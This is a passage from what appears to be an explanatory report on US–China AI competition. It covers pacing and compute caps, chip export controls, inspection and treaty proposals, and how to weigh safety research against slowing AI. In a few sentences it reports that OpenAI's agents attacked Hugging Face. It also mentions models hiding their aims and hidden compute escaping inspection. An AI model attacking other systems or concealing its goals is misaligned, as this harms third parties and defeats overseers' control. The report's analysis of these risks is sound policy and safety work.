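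In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at 9 to 1. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines whether the United States could do it without losing its lead. Pacing means slowing research on new capabilities, for example by capping the compute that companies may use for it, while they keep selling the AI they already have. Parrack concludes that the United States could do this, because its main advantage is a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research.

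A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the American company researches about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5) when both have equally capable AI. The American company could therefore slow down by nearly half and still match its Chinese counterpart.

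Parrack adds that compute would still be useful if the two countries' models were equally good. If China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine, China could spend half a unit on research and the United States could match it. China would then have half a unit left to run AI workers, and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much.

Suppose American companies can build AGI in two years at full speed and China is six months behind. If the Americans slowed to China's pace, they would take 3.8 years. If they stopped completely, China would reach their present level in six months and then need another 3.8 years, so AGI would arrive in 4.3 years. On these assumptions, the United States could delay AGI by nearly two years without giving up its lead, and stopping without China would add only six months. Two years is about what Amodei wants, but Lifland considers the American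 lead far too short for the slowdown he thinks necessary.

However, the figure of 1.9 may be too high. If American companies researched nearly twice as fast, their lead should be growing, but Sullivan describes a tight race. The race may be close partly because Chinese companies copy American work. Parrack warns that the lead is worth little if China can steal models or research secrets, and says a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security.

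Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling alone would not necessarily defeat the argument, because if the largest American company had a quarter of the country's compute, it would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China.

Slowing down enough to match China would be a much bigger step than most safety rules now under discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would change the American position by perhaps 1–2%.

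### What China is trying to do

Chinese companies want AGI. The founder of DeepSeek has called it his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The Chinese government has put more emphasis on the use of AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

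Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the companies' choices partly to this policy and partly to limits on what they can build. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a strategy of spreading models that anyone can download, adapting them to Chinese chips, and eventually selling chips and models together abroad.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments suggested a race to AGI. They add that researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and that anyone could download many top models, neither of which they would expect in a real race.

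This evidence is weaker than it was in 2025. Results like the mathematical proofs of 2026 give the Chinese government more reason to want AGI, and it could fund a secret project without announcing it. A shortage of chips can also look like a lack of ambition. Still, anyone who says China is certain to race has to explain why its government put so much effort into AI adoption while American companies moved ahead.

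### Controls on chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded in part by renting those chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

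The rule could slow Chinese development considerably. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. So some of the compute counted as American runs Chinese AI.

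Chip controls both help and hurt the chances of an agreement. They lengthen the American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down, and the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. But they give China reason to think that the United States wants to keep it behind rather than make AI safe. The Asia Society's analysis argues that withholding American chips will only speed up China's own efforts. A separate Chinese supply chain would be harder for outsiders to monitor.

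### How inspectors could check

An agreement to slow down needs a way for each side to check whether the other is complying. Inspectors could start at the chip factories, recording each new chip and following it to a registered data centre. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's AI chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

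Large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, needs roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show the building and its power supply. Inspectors could then count the chips and compare the total with the register.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. One method is to keep a record of each piece of computing and rerun a random sample on trusted machines. If a developer misreported 5% of the pieces, rerunning 60 random ones would catch it about 95% of the time. Another method is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange, which hampers large training runs much more than it hampers serving customers. Reinforcement learning makes this limit less reliable, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, which looks much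 like ordinary use.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a step that could be taken domestically first. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. The government would then cap the share for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

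All these checks risk exposing commercial and military secrets. Inspectors who looked closely enough to rule out cheating might learn how to build the models, so researchers are trying to design checks that show whether a country is complying without revealing much else.

### Why hidden compute becomes more dangerous

Better algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere and test a small version on a few machines. Carlsmith considers this a main obstacle to prolonged restraint, because "whatever compute escapes a given effort at restraint becomes increasingly potent" as algorithms improve.

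Suppose an agreement freezes official development, but a secret project has a fraction h of the compute that a frontier developer used before the freeze. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g every year, the project can match the pre-freeze frontier after ln(1/h) / ln(g) years.

| Hidden share of frontier compute | g = 1.9 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
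| 10% | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 0.1% | 10.8 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Patel and Han's results imply a rate of about 1.9 a year for small models between 2019 and 2025. A rate of 10 might be possible if AI did most of the research.

In practice, a secret project would probably take longer. The improvements of recent years came from researchers who shared results and ran large experiments, and an agreement could stop much of both. If AGI was still some way off when the agreement began, the project would also have to advance beyond the best AI of that time. So inspectors could delay AGI by years without finding every chip, but the agreement would have to become stricter over time to remain effective.

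Carlsmith also worries about what follows a halt. He distinguishes stopping all progress ("red-lighting") from approving further steps once they are safe ("green-lighting"). An international body could hardly judge whether a new model was safe to green-light without seeing secret algorithms, and it might concentrate control of AI in very few hands. A badly designed agreement could also give authoritarian governments an advantage. He still favours starting now to build the capacity to stop, so that people can use it if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

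### A halt or a slower pace

The most detailed treaty proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and require registration of any computing cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. People could keep using existing AI.

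A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at about 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach the training limit. But it would fit into two servers, so satellites couldn't detect it. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and to enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblower protection. They believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but say that technical progress could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

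The AI Futures Project calls this treaty Plan S. The group would accept either Plan S or its own proposal, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan S relies mainly on red-lighting. Plan A would let capabilities grow slowly, so it needs an institution that can approve each step, which is harder to set up. But Plan A would also give alignment researchers better models to study and let people have more of AI's benefits.

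Lifland proposes that the United States pause research on new capabilities as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to Plan B, which is to develop AI as slowly as it can without losing to China while trying to slow China down.

When they wrote Plan A, Lifland and colleagues expected international coordination to come before serious domestic rules, but they now think it may be good to start with domestic rules. Larsen and Dean similarly see the year under their compute cap as time to put Plan A or Plan S in place. That order makes sense because American auditors could test the verification methods before either country had to rely on them abroad.

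Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, which needs no treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, an arrangement they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Deterrence might hold for a while, but it works only if every government believes the threat, and if data centres became too secure to hack, states would have to threaten missile strikes. It also wouldn't stop algorithms from improving.

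### What governments have agreed

At the September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from both, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. The governments planned the next exchange for November.

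Four days after the announcement, the heads of six American companies met Trump to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it asks for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
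2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The Accord mentions that laws might follow, and it could indirectly slow a company whose auditors found something alarming. But a company could comply fully and still train larger models as fast as it liked.

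On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump was still refusing to cooperate on safety despite the summit. When he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

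Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December that he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

| Measure | Does it limit capabilities? |
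|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | No. Officials exchange views. |
| Incident channel | No. It may help to contain an accident or prevent a misunderstanding. |
| White House Accord | No, unless an audit leads a company to stop. |
| Rule on remote access to chips | Yes, for Chinese companies only. |
| "Joint guardrails" | Not so far. Neither government has published any terms. |

Only the chip rule limits anyone's capabilities, and the United States imposed it on China to stay ahead. Xi gave up little by appealing for safety while China is behind, since a slowdown at the frontier would help China catch up. The American refusal is more informative, but only about what one president wants, and he went from refusing to "integrate" to talking about joint guardrails in under two months.

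### What would show whether restraint is possible

Further statements about human control would tell us little, because a government can make them without giving anything up. Some events would be much better evidence that the two countries could slow down together:

- The dialogue produces a written text with a number in it, such as a limit on compute for research or the size of a training run that each side must report.
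- Inspectors from one country, or from a neutral body, count the chips in a data centre in the other.
- The United States offers China access to chips in return for inspections, and China accepts.
- Either government delays one of its own leading companies for safety reasons and keeps to the decision when a rival moves ahead.

A government that is racing to build AGI can still agree to exchange views, but it would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors into a secret programme. Even a small trial of inspections would therefore be stronger evidence than several summits that the two governments were willing to slow down. If a serious accident happened and both governments used the incident channel to tell each other what had gone wrong, they would also build some of the trust that a larger agreement needs.

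The clearest evidence that joint restraint is unlikely would be a large state project to build AGI first, especially in hidden or fortified data centres. It would also be a bad sign if either country offered real limits with workable inspections and the other refused. As of December 2026, neither government had published such an offer.

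## What the claim implies for how much safety work to do

The claim that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does is not enough to make safety research a priority, though people who believe the claim often conclude that it is. The return of Halley's Comet in 2061 is far more certain than anything about AGI, and it gives nobody a reason to fund safety research on it.

### What else has to be true

Three further premises would complete the argument:

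- Safety will not come automatically as developers make AI more useful.
- Research can make a difference in the time left.
- Developers will use the results.

There is fairly good evidence that safety won't come automatically. Companies do fix faults that annoy their customers, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the company had strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

It is much harder to judge whether research can make a difference in time. Researchers can measure how well a method works on today's models, but AGI may behave differently. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), a written debate between two LessWrong members, Seth Herd gives top priority to finding out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. He thinks people are mostly guessing.

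Believing that AGI will arrive makes safety work more urgent if the three premises are true, but it doesn't make them true. Someone who thinks AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 could accept all three and want far more safety research, while someone certain that it will arrive in 2028 could think two years is too short for research to help. Even if the premises are true, slowing AI down might be a better use of the same money.

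### Methods that developers would use

The competition that is supposed to make AGI certain also makes developers reluctant to use safety methods that slow them down or cost them sales. The more confident someone is that rivalry will force everyone to build AGI, the less they should expect developers to adopt such methods.

The claim is a reason to prefer cheap safety methods. Suppose one method would halve a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe, but costs so much that only one developer in five would use it. Another would cut the risk by only a fifth, but every developer would use it. If all the developers start with the same risk and are equally likely to build AGI first, the expensive method lowers the overall risk by a tenth and the cheap one lowers it by a fifth.

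Developers' behaviour so far fits this. Chatbot makers soon adopted RLHF, which was cheap, but OpenAI accepted expensive monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company.

However, companies are likely to invent cheap and popular methods by themselves, as Christiano said of RLHF. Independent researchers can probably contribute most by working on methods that are cheap to use but unprofitable to invent. For example, a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims might take years to develop and an hour to run. No single company has much reason to fund that work if its rivals will get the test for free.

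A company also has to decide which other activities to cut back to do more safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. If the company takes computing power for safety research from customers, new capabilities arrive when they would have anyway. If it takes the power from capabilities research, they arrive later. Safety researchers then have more time, but people also live longer with each level of danger.

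With Gan's baseline numbers, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. If that is right, a company could give up sales to do a good deal of safety research and still keep up with its rivals' research. The result depends partly on the regulator's limit on delay. In Gan's earlier model, a common rule with no such limit lowered the risk much further.

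Rules that bind every developer would also make expensive safety methods more useful, so researchers working on these methods depend on other people to get such rules adopted.

### Does certain arrival make effort pointless?

Some people conclude that if AGI is coming anyway, there is no point in doing anything about it. Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument. Cicero gives an example in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't help you. So there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you might be fated to recover by calling the doctor.

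Even if nobody could change when AGI arrives, people could still change how safe it is when it does, so they would still have a reason to do safety work.

The arrival claim doesn't imply that catastrophe is certain. If it did, the idle argument would be stronger, but even people who think catastrophe is nearly certain have not given up. *Seth Herd's Shortform* describes people who put the chance of doom at about 99% and try to stop AGI research altogether. They expect to fail but think every other plan is worse. Herd adds that others who have studied the same arguments for years, such as Christiano, think doom is much less likely.

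### A model of the gap

A simple model shows how much difference safety research or a delay could make. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let the gap be the date when safety methods are ready minus the date when AGI arrives. If the gap is two years, AGI comes two years before anyone can make it safe. If it is negative, safety comes first. Nobody knows either date, so treat the gap as normally distributed, with a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of 4. (The standard deviation would be 4 if, for example, the safety date had one of 3.2 years, the AGI date had one of 2.4, and the two were independent.) Then

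chance that safety comes first = Φ(−mean / standard deviation)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With these numbers, the chance is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.

| What changes | Mean gap | Chance that safety comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 31% |
| Researchers finish a year sooner | 1 year | 40% |
| AGI arrives a year later | 1 year | 40% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |
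| Researchers finish a year sooner, but their work brings AGI half a year closer | 1.5 years | 35% |

Finishing safety research a year sooner is worth exactly as much as delaying AGI by a year. Safety research that speeds up AGI is therefore still worth doing if it brings safety forward by more than it brings AGI forward. The known effects of safety research on the pace of AI have been weeks or months, so useful research would usually pass this test.

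The value of one year depends heavily on how hard people think alignment is:

| Mean gap at the start | Chance that safety comes first | Chance after closing the gap by a year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.6 points |
| 6 years | 6.7% | 10.6% | 3.9 points |
| 2 years | 30.9% | 40.1% | 9.3 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 points |
| −6 years | 93.3% | 96.0% | 2.7 points |

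Effort matters most when the outcome is in doubt. If AGI will probably arrive ten years before alignment is solved, gaining one year hardly helps. But each further year helps more than the last, and the tenth adds almost ten percentage points to the chance of solving alignment in time. So people who think alignment is very hard have good reason to prefer a treaty that might delay AGI by decades over research that might save a year, even if the treaty is much less likely to succeed.

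The value of extra safety work also depends on how uncertain the gap is. If the mean gap is 10 years and the standard deviation is 8 years, shortening the gap by a year raises the chance that safety research is ready before AGI by 2.5 percentage points. That is about four times the increase with a standard deviation of 4 years.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that some safety research needs more capable models. If researchers can't study a problem until an AI system shows it, delaying that system also delays the solution. Suppose half of the remaining safety work has to wait for better models. Delaying AGI by a year then delays safety by half a year, so the gap closes by only half a year and the chance that safety comes first rises to 35% rather than 40%. If all the work has to wait, the delay doesn't raise that chance at all.

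The amount of safety work that has to wait for more advanced models also affects when a delay would be most useful. Alexander's plan to save a lead until the last moment makes most sense if much of the work has to wait. If Amodei is right that present models already give researchers plenty to study, much of the work can be done now, and a delay now would add almost as much useful research time as the delay lasted.

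If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they may advance unusually fast when it ends and make up some of the lost time.

The model also assumes that safety work finishes on a single date, but researchers might make AI somewhat safer every year, and a method that works for one generation of models might fail for the next. A solution that arrives in time may go unused. If developers had only a three-in-four chance of using it, the 40% in the table would fall to 30%, slightly below the 31% before the extra year of research.

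The arrival dates of AGI and of safety methods may also move together. If AI takes over much of AI research, it could bring both forward by years, and the gap between them might hardly change. Delaying AGI also does harm that the gap doesn't measure, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

### How much safety gets now

The most useful list of charitable funding is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which combines published grants, announcements and estimates:

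| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion | |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice the amount for the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate, based on $130 million in grants so far |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own job advertisement |
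| All others listed | $50–65 million | $80–95 million | Mostly announcements and estimates |

This comes to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. The totals include some money twice, because funders also give to one another. On the other hand, the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only its public grants.

Companies spend far more on AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI). At that rate, it spends an amount equal to the donors' entire $1.8 billion in about 17 days. But much of Anthropic's computing power serves customers, and some of it goes to safety.

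In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company tracks its use of computing power. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July went to safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI used about 12%. These figures cover one week, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. The company expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

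Even a small share of a company's computing power can be worth a lot. Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $1.2 billion, or two thirds of what all the listed donors expect to give. Counting only donations therefore leaves out a large part of the money spent on safety.

Staff are harder to count. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on related policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His 2022 figures were 300 and 100. He listed organisations and guessed the number for each after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. One reader pointed out that he had revised his figures for past years sharply upward, and suggested that the new ones might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to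 2.

His count of 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined is certainly out of date, because Anthropic alone has since moved more engineers than that to safety and reliability work.

People who count papers get very different results depending on what they include:

| Who counted | Papers examined | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory | AI research in general | 2% (American papers from 2017 to 2021: 5%; Chinese papers: 1%) |
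| Somax and colleagues' conference tracker | 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, 2019–2026 | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | 12% |

The Georgetown figures come from Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that safety research has no accepted definition, so the Observatory had to write its own. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted work on reliability as well as safety, which helps to explain its higher figure.

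The most recent data come from a conference tracker. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper from three conferences by its title and abstract. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure leaves out one conference that had not yet taken place. Researchers outside the established safety organisations wrote most of the new papers. The tracker found 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but only 9 on control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned model could do. It doesn't cover reports and blog posts, where safety researchers often publish.

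None of these counts shows how companies divide their own research. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to work this out from what they publish. He found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers replied that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models.

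### What neglect does and does not show

When few people work on an important problem, a newcomer can often find something valuable that nobody has tried. That is a good reason to look at neglected problems first, but it doesn't show that anyone can solve them or that a particular project is worth funding.

A small share of spending doesn't prove that safety gets too little, because companies spend enormous sums on chips that safety researchers may not need to match. McAleese's readers disagreed about what to compare the field with. By his rough figures, about 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, about 3,000 researchers work on site at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and one person worked out the law of gravity.

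The field may also now be shorter of people who can lead good projects than of money to pay them. Donations are on course to triple in a year, while technical safety staff are growing by about 21% a year, if the rate McAleese found still roughly holds.

### Research first, slowing down first, or both

People who put safety research first usually think the gap is small or that nobody can delay AGI by much. Those who put slowing AI down first tend to think the gap is large, or expect little from current research. Grace argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping AI too much. She expects badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers a minor harm by comparison.

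It may be easier to double the small field of AI safety research than to slow the large industry building AGI. A researcher with three years left before AGI can contribute three years of work. A delay of less than two days would produce as much research, because all 600 technical researchers would gain the extra time, but very few people can delay AGI by two days. For 600 campaigners to do as much good as 600 additional researchers, they would have to win a delay of three years. A clumsy campaign could also turn people against the cause.

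Herd and cousin_it moved closer together over the course of their debate. cousin_it argues that activism to slow AI is undervalued, partly because AI companies move faster than the rest of society can respond. cousin_it points out that Ralph Nader never worked on car technology, yet his campaigning helped make cars safer. Herd doubts that such broad arguments can settle the matter, because so much depends on the particular project. He built simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates.

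They also consider whether some alignment work does harm by hiding signs of misalignment, since people might take less care if AI systems caused fewer alarming accidents. But it would be an enormous gamble for researchers to hold back, hoping that accidents will make people more careful, and then try to do all the work at the last minute. Public resignations involve a similar trade-off. They can alert people to the danger, but if everyone who is worried leaves, only the optimists will remain. The exchange suggests that ideally fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff would resign publicly, along with a larger share of their capabilities staff. Both writers want people to work urgently on alignment and on slowing AI down.

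The case for funding both safety research and efforts to slow AI is strongest if each has diminishing returns. Suppose that spending a share x of the available money on research closes the gap by √x years, and spending the rest on slowing AI closes it by √(1 − x) years. Spending everything on either one closes the gap by one year. An even split closes it by 1.4 years, which raises the chance that safety comes first from 31% to 44%. If research were twice as effective, the best split would still leave 20% for slowing AI. In that case, if research already had 95% of the money, the next dollar would do about twice as much good spent on slowing AI.

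*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument. Its author believes that far more money goes to making AGI safe during a race than to stopping the race, so the next dollar should go to stopping it, even if the donor has more hope for safety research. The post gives no figures, but McAleese's list offers some support. Only about 80 of the 500 non-technical staff he counts work for organisations he classes as advocacy groups, and not all of those groups want to slow AI. One commenter on the post added that people should prepare somewhat for every major possibility, whichever they think most likely.

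This applies only to the total effort, so a gifted interpretability researcher may still do the most good by staying in research while someone else lobbies for a treaty.

### Early work and late work

The value of safety work also depends on when people do it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about it, and the more likely they are to work on the wrong problem.

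He also gives four reasons to start early:

- People who are heading in the wrong direction lose less if they change course soon.
- Skills and influence that someone acquires early remain useful for longer.
- Early recruits and investments can multiply. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- Some research has to go through many stages in order, and extra people can't do the later stages first.

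When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey gave AI an even chance of roughly matching people by 2040. With so much time left, he thought research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while recruiting people might be worth ten times as much. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and expanding the field. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the danger was real or attract other academics.

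Events since then support him only in part. Nobody in 2014 could study the large language models that now worry people most. But RLHF carried over from Atari games to language models, so some early research proved useful for very different systems.

If AGI is two or three years away, as Hassabis expects, Ord's reasoning now favours direct work, because people can see the danger much more clearly and new recruits have little time to recruit others. A field growing by 21% a year becomes more than a hundred times larger in 25 years, but less than twice as large in three. Research that must go through many stages would have to start at once, and some of it could finish in time only if someone delayed AGI.

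Nobody can be sure of those two or three years, though. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence can't pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should coordinate their plans to allow for that uncertainty. Even Legg's forecast gives about a 50% chance that AGI comes after 2028. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish too late for the earlier dates but could be very useful if AGI arrives in 2035. It makes sense for most experienced researchers to work on problems they can solve within two years while some newcomers train for longer.
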